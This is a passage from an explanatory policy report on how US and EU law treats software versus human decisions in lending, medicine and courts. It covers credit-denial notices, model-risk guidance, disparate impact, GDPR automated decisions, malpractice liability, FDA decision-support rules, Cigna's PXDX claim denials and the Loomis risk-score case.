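A loan officer at another bank reads the same application and notes that the man will retire in two years, halfway through the loan. The officer also doubts that the car would sell for enough to repay the balance. The notice lists two reasons, "income insufficient for amount of credit requested" and "value or type of collateral not sufficient." Regulation B requires these reasons to come from the parts of the file the officer reviewed.

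These reasons are easier to understand, and the man could answer them, for instance by showing that he has a good pension. But an officer who distrusted older borrowers could have written the same notice. As with hiring, a recorded rule is easier to challenge, because an examiner can look up how many points the scorecard gives each age group and recalculate the total. The officer's file shows what the officer could have considered, but not what decided the outcome.

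Many lenders combine scores with personal judgement. A bank might refuse everyone below 140, approve everyone above 200 and send the rest to an officer. If the officer then refused this man, the notice would have to draw on both the score and the officer's assessment. The bank would therefore still have to explain the score even though a person made the final decision, which puts the applicant in a stronger position than most of the hiring thresholds do.

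Machine learning makes scores harder to explain. A scorecard gives each factor a fixed number of points, but in a more complex model, the effect of a high card balance may depend on income, payment history and dozens of other details. The lender must still give the real reasons for its decision, so it needs a separate method to estimate which factors mattered most, and two reasonable methods can produce different lists.

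### What bank supervisors expect of a model

Banks also answer to supervisors, who worry that a faulty model could cause large losses. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve set out its expectations in a supervisory letter known as SR 11-7, which defined a model as a quantitative method that turns data into quantitative estimates. The definition included methods that relied wholly on expert judgement, provided that the output was quantitative. It could therefore cover a committee that converted its opinions into a probability of default, but not an officer who read a file and wrote "decline".

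On April 17, 2026, three federal agencies replaced this guidance with what the Fed calls SR 26-2. According to the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), the new version draws on fifteen years of experience and places more emphasis on how much risk a model poses to a particular bank. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with over $30 billion in assets.

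The new definition is narrower. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* defines a model as a "complex" quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories. This excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules with no such theory behind them. A footnote confirms the reported exclusion of generative AI and also excludes agentic AI, describing both as "novel and rapidly evolving." The guidance still covers other AI models, such as a machine-learning credit score.

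A large bank could assess the car loan in four ways:

| Method | Covered by SR 26-2? |
|---|---|
| A statistical or machine-learning credit score | Yes |
| A fixed rule against lending on cars over ten years old | No, unless a statistical, economic or financial theory underpins it |
| A language model that reads the file and recommends an answer | No, because it is generative AI |
| A loan officer's judgement | No, because it is not a quantitative method |

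Under the guidance, good practice includes testing whether a credit score's design makes sense, usually before the bank first uses it. The bank then compares the score's predictions with what borrowers did and keeps monitoring the results. Independent experts should be able to challenge the model and have enough standing to get it changed. The bank should also document the model and list it in an inventory.

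The guidance sets no such expectations for the officer's judgement. A bank can supervise its officers in other ways, such as lending limits, written credit policies, second signatures and reviews of past loans. But it is not similarly expected to show, before an officer starts work, that the officer's opinions predict default.

SR 26-2 is not binding, which weakens this difference. The Federal Reserve states that failing to follow it will not lead to supervisory criticism, although supervisors can still act if poor model management leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out that banks must still manage generative AI under their general risk controls. The agencies plan to request information about banks' use of AI but had not yet done so when CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) appeared in July.

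Still, the exclusion means that banks get the least specific guidance on the least familiar tool. A bank that replaced a long-established credit score with a language model would no longer have the guidance to follow for that tool, even though the language model might be harder to validate. Regulation B would still require the bank to send accurate reasons for a denial, and a language model's written explanation of its recommendation may not reflect what produced that recommendation.

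### Disparate impact since July 2026

Until this year, Regulation B also recognized disparate impact, under the name "effects test," with a business defence much like the one in employment law. The CFPB removed the test in an April 2026 rule that took effect on July 21, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026). Under the new text, a lender that uses a neutral criterion breaks the law only if it intends the criterion as a proxy for a protected characteristic.

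The CFPB argued that the act, unlike Title VII, contains no language about the effects of a practice. Earlier regulators had relied on congressional committee reports, which the bureau did not think could override the text. Opponents replied that Congress passed the act shortly after *Griggs* and used similar words. They also noted that the act makes punitive damages depend partly on whether a violation was intentional, which suggests that some violations are not.

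Many of the roughly 64,500 comments on the proposal opposed it. Some commenters argued that disparate impact matters most for automated credit models, where intent is hard to prove. The bureau answered that lenders would still be liable for using proxies or pretexts, and that disparate impact liability could burden AI developers and discourage models that expand access to credit. In any case, it considered this a matter for Congress.

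As in employment law, the change favours software over people, because a program has no intent for a plaintiff to prove. In the amended commentary, the CFPB also says that scoring systems generally treat applicants objectively and "thus avoid problems of disparate treatment," but that disparate treatment could occur where a lender combines a score with individual discretion.

How much this matters depends on the loan. The Fair Housing Act separately covers mortgages, and the Supreme Court confirmed in 2015 that it allows disparate impact claims. Car loans have no second federal protection like this. State laws may fill part of the gap, but lenders are contesting those too. The Mortgage Bankers Association has asked a federal court to strike down a new disparate impact rule in New Jersey, arguing that it pushes lenders toward race-conscious choices (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association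 sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). Federal enforcement has also weakened beyond the CFPB, as the Federal Trade Commission stopped bringing disparate impact claims in August (Berry, 2026, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*).

Courts may not accept the bureau's reading. The Supreme Court has never decided whether this act allows disparate impact claims. Two appeals courts have held that it does, though one of those decisions was later vacated on other grounds, and two more have assumed so without deciding. On October 29 the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued to overturn the rule (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). It was the second such lawsuit (Law360, *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*). A cautious lender might therefore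 keep testing its models for unequal effects.

### When a score counts as the decision in Europe

European law gives credit applicants more rights when software decides than when a person does. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects. A lender may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the applicant, if a law authorizes it, or if the applicant explicitly consents. Where the lender relies on a contract or consent, the applicant can give their view, contest the result and ask for a person to intervene. Article 22 does not cover refusals that a loan officer makes without the help of software.

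This meant a lender could avoid the rules by buying a score, having an employee approve the refusal, and arguing that a person had decided. The EU Court of Justice largely closed this loophole in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor SCHUFA score. When the applicant asked how it had calculated the score, SCHUFA described its method in general terms but treated the details as a trade secret. It also argued that the lenders made the decisions.

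The court held that producing the score is an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise, the court reasoned, applicants would face a gap in their protection, because the agency would know how the score worked but would have made no decision, and the lender would have made the decision but could not explain the score. The ruling answers part of the criticism, reported by Crootof and colleagues, that the GDPR can miss an automated step before the final decision.

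The ruling leaves open how heavily a lender must rely on a score to count as drawing on it "strongly". The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal almost every time. A lender that refused half of its low-scoring applicants would be a harder case. SCHUFA responded that most of its customers considered its scores important but not usually decisive on their own. If lenders say the same, someone will have to compare the scores with the outcomes to check.

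In a 2025 case involving Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a mobile phone company had refused someone a contract worth about ten euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court ruled that the explanation given to an applicant must let them understand which of their data mattered and how. Explaining how different data would have changed the result might be enough, but handing over a complicated formula would not. That kind of explanation would tell the car buyer that a newer car and lower card balances would still leave him five points short, which his American notice omits.

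In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording the article to make clear that an automated decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made it. That would make it easier for lenders to justify full automation. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 went further. It generally allows solely automated decisions, with safeguards, unless they rely on especially sensitive data such as health records.

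EU consumer credit law has moved in the other direction. Under a 2023 directive that member states had to apply from November 20, 2026, borrowers can request an explanation and a human review whenever a credit assessment "involves" automated processing of their data. The test omits the word "solely", so a lender cannot avoid the duty by adding a quick human sign-off. A lender that used only a loan officer would still avoid it.

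### Whether software should explain more than people do

Philosophers disagree about whether these extra duties are fair. John Zerilli, Alistair Knott, James Maclaurin and Colin Gavaghan argued in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019) that critics often hold AI to an unrealistically high standard. People do not know how their own brains produce a judgement. When judges or officials give reasons, they refer to beliefs, goals and evidence, and may leave out influences they never noticed.

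Zerilli and colleagues use the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between explaining behaviour by its physical causes, by the design of the system, and by the beliefs and aims that would make the behaviour reasonable. We normally accept the last kind of explanation from people. They think we should usually accept it from algorithms too, and that when we demand to see an algorithm's inner workings, we are asking for something we would never ask of a person.

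A 2005 psychology experiment by Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues supports their doubts about the reasons people give. Participants chose the more attractive of two faces. The researchers then secretly switched some of the photographs and asked participants to explain their choice. Most didn't notice, and many confidently explained why they had picked a face they had rejected. Choosing a face is far less consequential than refusing a loan, and an officer has a file and a credit policy to refer to. But the result suggests that an officer could sincerely put the wrong reason on a notice.

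Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh disagree that the standards should always match. In *Algorithmic and human decision making: for a double standard of transparency* (2022), they identify two kinds of situation in which algorithms should have to be more transparent than people, and discuss the implications for areas such as automated transport. Their argument holds even if people are not transparent, as long as explanations that serve us well for people sometimes fail for software.

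The applicant who was refused a car loan mostly wants to know what counted against him, whether it is true, and what he could change. "Your card balances are too high" helps with all three whether a model or a loan officer made the decision, so Zerilli and colleagues seem right in this case. He would learn little from a list of the model's weights or a scan of the officer's brain.

But the ordinary reason can be true and still hide a fault in the software. Suppose the man's address history was missing, and the program treated the blank as zero months. The notice would correctly list "length of residence" as a factor. A loan officer would probably have seen the blank and asked him about it. To find the software's mistake, someone would have to check how it handles missing data.

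Scale is another reason to ask for more information about software. The same fault would affect every applicant with a missing address, and an engineer who found it could fix it for all of them at once. The extra information would mainly be useful to an auditor or supervisor. This suggests holding what the applicant receives to the same standard whether a person or software decides, and setting a higher standard for what the lender must be able to show a supervisor about its software.

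Holding scoring software to a higher standard costs the lender money, whichever side is right. If the lender finds it too expensive and returns the decision to an officer, nobody gets a better explanation of the officer's judgement. Whether borrowers would be worse off depends on how officers treat them compared with the software.

### What automation has meant for borrowers

*Rise of the Machines*, by Mark Jansen, Hieu Nguyen and Amin Shams, reports the closest test for a car loan. A lender randomly assigned about 140,000 car loan applications to either human underwriters or an algorithm. The algorithm's loans earned 10.2 percent more profit per loan and had a 6.8 percent lower default rate, even though they carried higher interest rates. The advantage was larger for complicated loans. Random assignment makes it unlikely that the algorithm merely received easier cases, but the experiment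 covered only one lender. Because borrowers paid more interest, not all of the lender's gain was good for them.

Sabrina Howell, Theresa Kuchler and colleagues used the Paycheck Protection Program to study Black-owned businesses' access to credit in *Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access* (2024). The US government guaranteed the pandemic loans that private lenders made under the program, so lenders faced almost no credit risk, and differences in risk could not easily explain whom they served. In an earlier version of the paper, the researchers found that Black-owned businesses were 12.1 percentage points more likely than other businesses to get their loan from an online "fintech" lender, after adjusting for location, industry, loan size and other characteristics. This gap is about 70 percent of fintech lenders' average share of loans.

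Such a gap could reflect where businesses chose to apply. Stronger evidence comes from small banks that automated their own processing. Their lending to Black-owned businesses rose afterwards, and rose more in places with more racial prejudice. Howell and colleagues conclude that automation removed some human bias, but also made small loans worthwhile and let banks serve more distant customers. If an audit rule led a bank to return to manual processing, these businesses could lose all three benefits. The case is less clear in ordinary lending, because someone also has to predict who will repay.

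Software has a smaller and less consistent benefit for mortgages. Robert Bartlett, Adair Morse, Richard Stanton and Nancy Wallace studied mortgage interest rates in *Consumer-lending discrimination in the FinTech Era* (2022). Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac guarantee many US mortgages, and they charge for credit risk mainly according to the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the house's value. Two borrowers in the same category on these measures pose the same credit risk to the lender, so a difference in their rates must have another cause.

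In a 2019 version, Bartlett and colleagues found that Black and Latino borrowers paid 7.9 basis points (0.079 percentage points) more interest on loans to buy a home, or about $237 in the first year of a $300,000 mortgage. They estimated that the gap was about 40 percent smaller at fintech lenders than at face-to-face lenders. But in the published version, fintech lenders' gap was similar to other lenders' on the guaranteed loans, and smaller only on loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration. A lender that uses software and never meets the borrower can still charge more to people who are less likely to shop around.

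Neil Bhutta, Aurel Hizmo and Daniel Ringo studied refusals in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (2025). Their data included recommendations from government-backed automated underwriting systems, which do not see an applicant's race. These systems were also less likely to recommend approval for minority applicants. Differences in measured risk, such as credit scores and debt, explained most of the racial gap in refusals. A gap of one to two percentage points remained, at least partly because of risk factors missing from the data. Biased officers therefore seem to account for only a small part of the difference in refusals, and removing them would leave most of it in place.

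Replacing one kind of software with another can also affect groups of borrowers differently. In *Predictably Unequal?* (2022), Andreas Fuster, Paul Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues compared a traditional statistical model of mortgage default with a machine-learning model trained on the same kind of data. The newer model predicted default more accurately, but Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to be rated safer than before. A lender that adopted it could therefore widen the gap between groups. Since July, the CFPB would no longer treat that gap as a violation of Regulation B unless the lender had intended it.

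## Medicine: liability for clinicians and sign-off at insurers

A lender is responsible for its credit decisions whether an officer or a program makes them, but in medicine the law places much of the responsibility on the individual clinician. A physician who consults software therefore has to think about how its advice would look in a lawsuit. Depending on the case, this can discourage or encourage the use of accurate software. In many states, a health insurer can't deny a claim on medical grounds until a clinician has reviewed it, which gives insurers a reason to make the review as quick as possible.

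### Malpractice and the standard of care

A patient who sues a physician for malpractice generally must prove that the physician owed them a duty, failed to meet the standard of care, and caused an injury that the law compensates. The standard of care is roughly what a reasonably competent physician in the same field would have done in similar circumstances. A bad outcome alone does not prove malpractice, because competent treatment sometimes fails.

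Expert witnesses, usually other physicians, tell the jury what the standard of care required. They rely heavily on what physicians ordinarily do, so a better-than-usual treatment can fall outside the standard until enough physicians adopt it.

The patient may also be able to sue the hospital or the software's manufacturer, though how such suits would work for AI is less settled. Sullivan and Schweikart (2019), in *Are Current Tort Liability Doctrines Adequate for Addressing Injury Caused by AI?*, see complex questions for both physicians and manufacturers, particularly if neither can explain the software's recommendation.

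### Following or rejecting the advice

The legal scholars Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen tabulated eight possible cases in a 2019 article in the medical journal *JAMA*. The cases differ in whether an AI system recommends standard care or something unusual, whether its advice is right for the patient, and whether the physician follows it. The table assumes that a physician who rejects unusual advice gives standard care instead.

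| AI's advice | Was it right? | Physician follows it | Physician rejects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard care | Yes | No injury | **Injury, probably liable** |
| Standard care | No | Injury, probably not liable | No injury |
| Unusual care | Yes | No injury | Injury, probably not liable |
| Unusual care | No | **Injury, probably liable** | No injury |

The physician is probably liable in only two of the eight cases, those in which the physician departed from standard care and the patient was harmed as a result. Across the eight cases, a physician who gives standard care avoids liability whatever the AI recommends and whatever the outcome.

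Suppose an AI system recommends an unusual drug dose for 100 patients and is right about 80 of them. If the physician follows the advice every time, 20 patients are injured and could win a lawsuit. If the physician always gives the standard dose, 80 patients are injured, but none of them has much of a case. The standard dose is legally safer for the physician but injures four times as many patients. In the earlier cost model, the expected penalty for harm caused by standard care is close to zero.

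The same reasoning can discourage a physician from consulting the AI at all. If they intend to give standard care anyway, consulting it takes time, leaves a record and, according to the table, offers no legal benefit. MedTech Dive summarized the authors' concern that physicians would use AI only to confirm decisions they had already made, and patients would lose the benefit of a system that outperforms people. Gerke still gave similar advice in October 2025, telling Medical Economics (2025) that using AI as a "confirmatory tool" was safest for now.

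This could change if AI becomes part of the standard of care, as the three scholars expected it might. A physician could then be liable for failing to consult a widely used and accurate system.

### How mock jurors judge AI treatment advice

The table describes legal doctrine, but at trial the jury usually decides whether the physician behaved reasonably. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) tested how potential jurors would respond, using an online experiment with a nationally representative sample of 2,000 American adults. Each participant received one of four stories, in which an AI recommended either standard or nonstandard care and the physician either accepted or rejected the recommendation. The patient was harmed in every story, and participants then judged the physician's decision.

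When the AI had recommended standard care, participants judged physicians more favourably for accepting the advice than for rejecting it, which matches the table. But when the AI had recommended nonstandard care, rejecting the advice and providing standard care did not protect physicians in the same way. Participants seemed to consider both whether the physician had followed the AI and whether the care was standard.

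The first result gives physicians a reason to consult AI, because advice that supports standard care can help them defend that care later. The second weakens the incentive to ignore unusual advice, since a physician who rejects it may not be much safer from liability than one who follows it. Stremitzer said in Relias Media's *Artificial Intelligence Viewed Favorably by Juries, Research Suggests* that the liability system might not undermine the use of AI tools, contrary to a common opinion. He still advised doctors to reject a recommendation they strongly believed to be wrong, because doing so could prevent harm.

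Unlike jurors in a real trial, participants read only a short written story, heard no competing experts and did not deliberate. Most real claims end before a jury decides anything. Physicians' beliefs about the law may also influence them more than how a jury would behave. *How Much Can Potential Jurors Tell Us About Liability* (2021) points out that liability is likely to affect the hospitals that choose AI tools and the companies that build them as well, and both may rely on their lawyers' reading of doctrine rather than on surveys of jurors.

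### When the AI finds what the radiologist missed

Radiology raises a different problem from the choice of an unusual treatment. A radiologist who overlooks a brain bleed may have made a mistake, and the software's output may be evidence of it.

Bernstein and colleagues tested this in an experiment published in *NEJM AI* in May 2025. According to *AI radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces lawsuits*, a post by AZmed, which sells radiology software, 1,334 American adults read about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. The researchers divided them among five versions of the story. In one, the radiologist worked without AI. In another, the AI also missed the problem, and in a third, the AI flagged it. The other two added information about how often the AI was wrong.

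For the brain bleed, 72.9 percent of participants sided with the patient when the AI had flagged the bleed, compared with half when the AI had also missed it. The share was also notably higher when the AI had flagged the bleed than when the radiologist had worked without AI. The study used five versions of two stories, so each percentage is based on roughly 130 people. Small differences between versions could be due to chance, but a gap of 23 points is unlikely to be.

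Telling participants how often the AI made errors helped the radiologist. One version gave the AI's false omission rate, the share of the scans it cleared that did contain a bleed. When the AI had also missed the bleed, a third of participants sided with the patient if they knew this rate, compared with half if they did not, according to Medicine@Brown (2025). Bernstein said that the error rates "clearly reduced the perceived liability", so a radiologist's lawyer has a good reason to present them if the judge allows it.

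The 72.9 percent figure covers only cases in which the radiologist had already missed something. A hospital that relied on it alone might decide not to buy the software, because the figure leaves out the misses that the software would prevent. Suppose a radiologist working without AI misses ten bleeds, all ten patients sue, and juries side with half of them, so the radiologist loses five cases. Now suppose that software flags eight of the ten bleeds. The radiologist corrects six of the errors but wrongly dismisses the other two alerts, which leaves four misses. At the experiment's rates, juries would side with about 1.5 of the two patients whose alerts the radiologist dismissed and one of the two whose bleeds the AI also missed. The radiologist would lose about 2.5 cases instead of five.

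On these numbers, the software would increase the radiologist's losses only if they wrongly dismissed at least six of the eight alerts. That is more likely if the tool raises so many false alarms that people stop taking it seriously. A stored alert could also help patients discover an error they would otherwise not have known about. If only five of the original ten patients would have sued without the software, but all four would sue with it, the radiologist would expect to lose 2.5 cases either way. Whether using AI helps the radiologist legally thus depends on how well they respond to its alerts and how many errors would stay hidden without it.

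### Reading the scan once or twice

In a second study, published in *Nature Health* on March 10, 2026, Bernstein and other researchers tested how the order of work affects liability. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports that nearly 300 mock jurors took part, in two groups. In the scenario, described in AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026), a physician needed to know whether a stroke patient had bleeding in the brain before giving a clot-dissolving drug. The AI flagged a bleed, but the radiologist reported none. The patient received the drug, which worsened the bleeding and caused irreversible injury.

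The case presented to mock jurors had two versions, with the same mistake and the same injury in both. In one, the radiologist read the scan once, with the AI's result already available. In the other, the radiologist read it alone first and then again after seeing the result. Nearly 75 percent of the jurors found against the radiologist who read the scan once, and 53 percent found against the one who read it twice.

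The study did not investigate the reason for the difference. Jurors may have taken the additional reading as a sign of care, or as evidence that the bleed was hard to see. Either way, a hospital can reduce its radiologists' liability without giving up the software if it accepts slower work. Bernstein acknowledged the slowdown in an interview with AJMC (2026) and said each practice would have to weigh it for itself. An extra two minutes on each of 60 scans would take two hours of a radiologist's day.

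The experiment did not measure whether reading twice catches more bleeds. That seems plausible, because a radiologist who forms an opinion first is less likely to depend on the software. But the jurors gave credit for reading twice even though it had failed, so a hospital could gain some of the legal benefit from a cursory first reading.

### Which medical software the FDA reviews

Malpractice law applies after something has gone wrong. The Food and Drug Administration can examine software before anyone uses it, but only if the software counts as a medical device, so this earlier review never applies to a physician's own diagnosis.

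In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress excluded some software that advises clinicians from the definition of a device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency's current guidance, explains the four conditions that such software has to meet:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals such as a heart tracing.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
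- It gives recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient.
- It is intended to let the professional independently review the basis for its advice, so that they do not rely primarily on it.

For the last condition, the agency recommends that developers describe in plain language how the software works, which data it relies on and how well it performed in clinical studies. The software should also show which facts about the patient it used and which were missing. Software for urgent decisions does not qualify, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to check the basis for its suggestion. The FDA adds that urgency increases automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestion.

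Small changes in a product can therefore change how closely the FDA looks at it.

| Software | FDA's approach |
|---|---|
| Looks for a suspected growth on a scan | Regulates it as a device |
| Turns a radiologist's written findings into a draft report with a diagnosis | Does not intend to enforce device requirements |
| Lists treatments for kidney failure from published guidelines and explains how they fit the patient | Does not consider it a device if the clinician can review the basis |
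| Predicts a patient's future risk of heart problems from blood pressure, smoking and similar facts | Does not intend to enforce device requirements |
| Predicts the same risk for the next 24 hours | Regulates it as a device |

The FDA treats the draft report and the long-term prediction leniently under its policy on software that gives a single recommendation. Ordinarily, the software should offer options and let the clinician choose. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions, the FDA does not intend to enforce its requirements.

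The FDA's current guidance dates from January 29, 2026 and replaced a version issued three weeks earlier. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) reports that the FDA issued the earlier version without first seeking public comment, and that Commissioner Makary said it was meant to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". In the revision, the FDA kept the limit on urgent decisions but moved it from one condition to another. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA’s Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the FDA still has not explained when a decision counts as "time critical".

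Like the hiring laws, this exemption depends on a person's part in the decision. Colorado asks an employer for evidence that someone independently reviewed an applicant, whereas the FDA asks whether the developer designed the software so that a clinician could review its advice. The software does not become a device even if a physician with six minutes per patient accepts every suggestion without looking at the reasons.

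This gives developers a good reason to explain their products. It also encourages them to leave out images and to present a conclusion as a suggestion, since either choice can spare them a costly review. The physician then becomes the main check on software that no regulator examined before its release.

### What patients may lose if physicians avoid AI

The harm from discouraging AI depends on how much better it is than the physician. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) accompanied a study in *Science* that compared the company's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, with generalist physicians. MAI-DxO works in steps, according to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026), while many medical AI systems receive all the facts about a patient at once. Software called an orchestrator runs a simulated panel of experts, which decides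 what to ask the patient, which tests to order and how to revise its ideas as results come in.

The researchers tested it on 304 very difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and on a separate set of more typical emergency cases.

| Cases | MAI-DxO | Physicians with reference materials | Physicians without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very difficult | 83% | 36% | 22% |
| Typical emergency | 80% | 47% | Not reported |

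The emergency cases are better evidence about everyday medicine than the journal's cases, which it selects for being unusual. In 100 emergency cases like those in the study, the AI would miss about 20 diagnoses and the physicians about 53. If fear of liability kept the physicians from consulting the AI, up to 33 patients could go without a correct diagnosis that it would have provided.

That is an upper estimate, because the cases were simulated. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the study did not include teams of specialists, whom generalists often consult on difficult cases, and did not measure patient outcomes. A real patient can also come back a week after a missed diagnosis, which the simulation did not allow. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston in which patients will use the system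 and physicians will assess them independently.

Harvard Medical School's *LLM outperformed physicians on clinical tasks* describes a large comparison in which an AI model did better than physicians on a range of tasks, including some based on data from a real emergency room.

Even in a real hospital, the most important comparison for liability would be between physicians who consult the AI and physicians who don't. Physicians may reject correct advice, and the table of eight cases suggests they would be most tempted to do so in very difficult cases, where the AI's lead was largest and a correct answer is most likely to look strange. But an unusual diagnosis is less risky to act on than an unusual treatment, because a physician can often confirm the diagnosis with an ordinary test and then treat the patient in the standard way.

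### How Cigna's doctors signed denials

A treating physician may lose a lawsuit for relying too heavily on software. A doctor who reviews claims for an insurer has different incentives, because a denial saves the insurer money and the patient rarely challenges it.

In 2023 the news organizations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum investigated a system called PXDX at Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers. Cigna had listed the tests and procedures it accepted for particular illnesses. A program compared each claim with the list and flagged those that did not match. Company doctors then signed the denials in batches, which one former Cigna doctor said took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time."

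Internal records show that the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours of work, compared with 25,000 hours if each claim had taken five minutes. One doctor rejected 121,000 claims in those two months.

Nick van Terheyden, a physician insured through his employer, was among the patients affected. Cigna refused to pay $350 for a blood test that confirmed he had a vitamin D deficiency. When he first appealed, another Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency. An independent reviewer overruled the company seven months after the test, and Cigna paid.

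Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that PXDX let its doctors reject claims without examining them. It said it had created the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and that the reviews did not deny anyone care because they took place after treatment. Former Cigna doctors confirmed to the reporters that the system quickly rejected claims. The records do not show how many of the denials were wrong. Alan Muney, the former executive who led the team behind PXDX, defended it as a cheap way to refuse claims that Cigna had a right to refuse.

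PXDX made it profitable for Cigna to refuse claims that had previously been cheaper to pay. In 2014 the company was paying for a nerve test without reviewing the claims. It estimated, in a calculation that became public, that adding the test to the PXDX list would produce 17,800 denials a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. Former executives said that an ordinary denial, with a nurse and a doctor reviewing the file, could cost a few hundred dollars to process. At $200 each, 17,800 ordinary reviews would have cost about $3.6 million, more than the denials would have saved.

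If regulators had required a full review by a doctor at that price, instead of a one-second signature, Cigna would probably have kept paying for the nerve test without reviewing the claims. Patients would have gained, though Cigna would also have paid for some tests that served no purpose. If a doctor could have properly reviewed each claim in five minutes for about $15, the reviews would have cost around $267,000 a year, and denying claims would still have been worthwhile for Cigna.

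Wrong denials cost the insurer little because few patients contest them. Cigna expected only 5 percent of people to appeal a PXDX denial. Appeals appear to be even rarer in general. PBS News Hour cites federal data showing that insurers issued more than 49 million denials in 2021 and that customers appealed about 0.2 percent of them. For most employer plans, federal law also generally limits what a patient can win in court to the denied benefit, so an insurer that loses mostly pays what it already owed.

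### California's rule on who may deny care

Many states already required a doctor to review medical denials when Cigna introduced PXDX, and the company met that requirement with a doctor's signature. One former executive said the company's lawyers had approved the idea, although colleagues thought it might fall into a "legal gray zone". Maryland's insurance regulator told the reporters that a medical director who only rubber-stamped the software's output would have difficulty complying with state law.

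California has since passed a more explicit law, *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (California Legislature, 2024), under which software may not "deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another competent health professional may decide whether care is necessary, and they must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. The law also applies to claims for care the patient has already received, so Cigna's point about timing would not exempt a system like PXDX. It took effect in January 2025, according to Fenwick's *California’s SB 1120 Regulates AI in Health Plan Utilization Review*.

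California already required a clinician's sign-off before SB 1120, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. SB 1120 specifies what the clinician must consider and adds rules for the software. The tool must use information about the individual patient and may not rely only on group data. The insurer must periodically review the tool's performance, and state regulators may inspect it. Regulators can fine an insurer for each failure, and a wilful violation by a health plan is a crime.

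A doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a claim and never opens the file could not meet this standard. But the act sets no minimum review time and does not require insurers to record how long each review took. A doctor who opened the file for twenty seconds and then accepted the software's suggestion might or might not comply, and the patient could not find out. The insurer must explain the clinical reasons in the denial letter and give the treating provider the name and direct telephone number of the person responsible. These duties make a denial easier to challenge, which helps only the patients who challenge it.

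The act is more lenient towards approvals. Its ban on decisions by software lists denials, delays and changes but not approvals, although another sentence reserves every "determination of medical necessity" for a clinician. If regulators accept automated approvals, this difference in scrutiny would benefit patients. An insurer could approve a claim with software at almost no cost but would have to pay a doctor to refuse it, so it might often choose to pay claims for inexpensive tests.

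It is hard to tell from the number of denials whether SB 1120 has had this effect. California insurers already needed a clinician's signature before 2025, so comparing denials with earlier years would measure only the effect of the more detailed rule and any new enforcement. Denials can also rise or fall because insurers change what they cover or doctors submit different claims. Better evidence would be the time reviewers spend on each file, how often they reject the software's suggestion, and how often independent reviewers overturn the result. The first two would be in the insurers' records, which state regulators can ask to see but patients and researchers usually cannot.

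## Courts and legal practice: risk scores, AI evidence and lawyers' duties

Judges also use software to help them decide, but a defendant generally cannot sue a judge over a bad decision. Judges answer instead to appeals courts, the press and, in many US states, voters. They face more scrutiny for releasing someone who then commits a crime than for jailing someone who would have caused no trouble, because the first mistake is public and nobody can find out about the second.

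### Risk scores and *State v. Loomis*

A pretrial risk score estimates how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or face a new arrest before trial. A sentencing score estimates the risk of reoffending later. Kentucky has scored defendants before trial since 1976, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis. The version in use from 2011 to 2013 was a checklist of yes-or-no questions, mostly about criminal history. Totals of 0 to 5 points counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high. Judges heard only the level, so they heard "moderate" for a defendant with 6 or 13 points and "high" for one with 14.

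COMPAS, the program in the Wisconsin sentencing case, is more complicated, and its maker keeps the formula secret. Eric Loomis, who received a six-year sentence for attempting to flee the police, argued that this secrecy violated his right to due process because he could not challenge the score's scientific validity. He also objected that COMPAS took gender into account. The Wisconsin Supreme Court (2016) ruled against him in *State v. Loomis* but limited how judges may use the score. They may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and they must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. The report that presents the score must also warn the judge that:

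- the formula is a trade secret
- scores rely on data about groups and cannot identify a particular person as high-risk
- no study had validated COMPAS on Wisconsin's population
- some studies had questioned whether it rates too many minority offenders as high-risk
- its developers designed it to help prison and probation officials, not sentencing judges.

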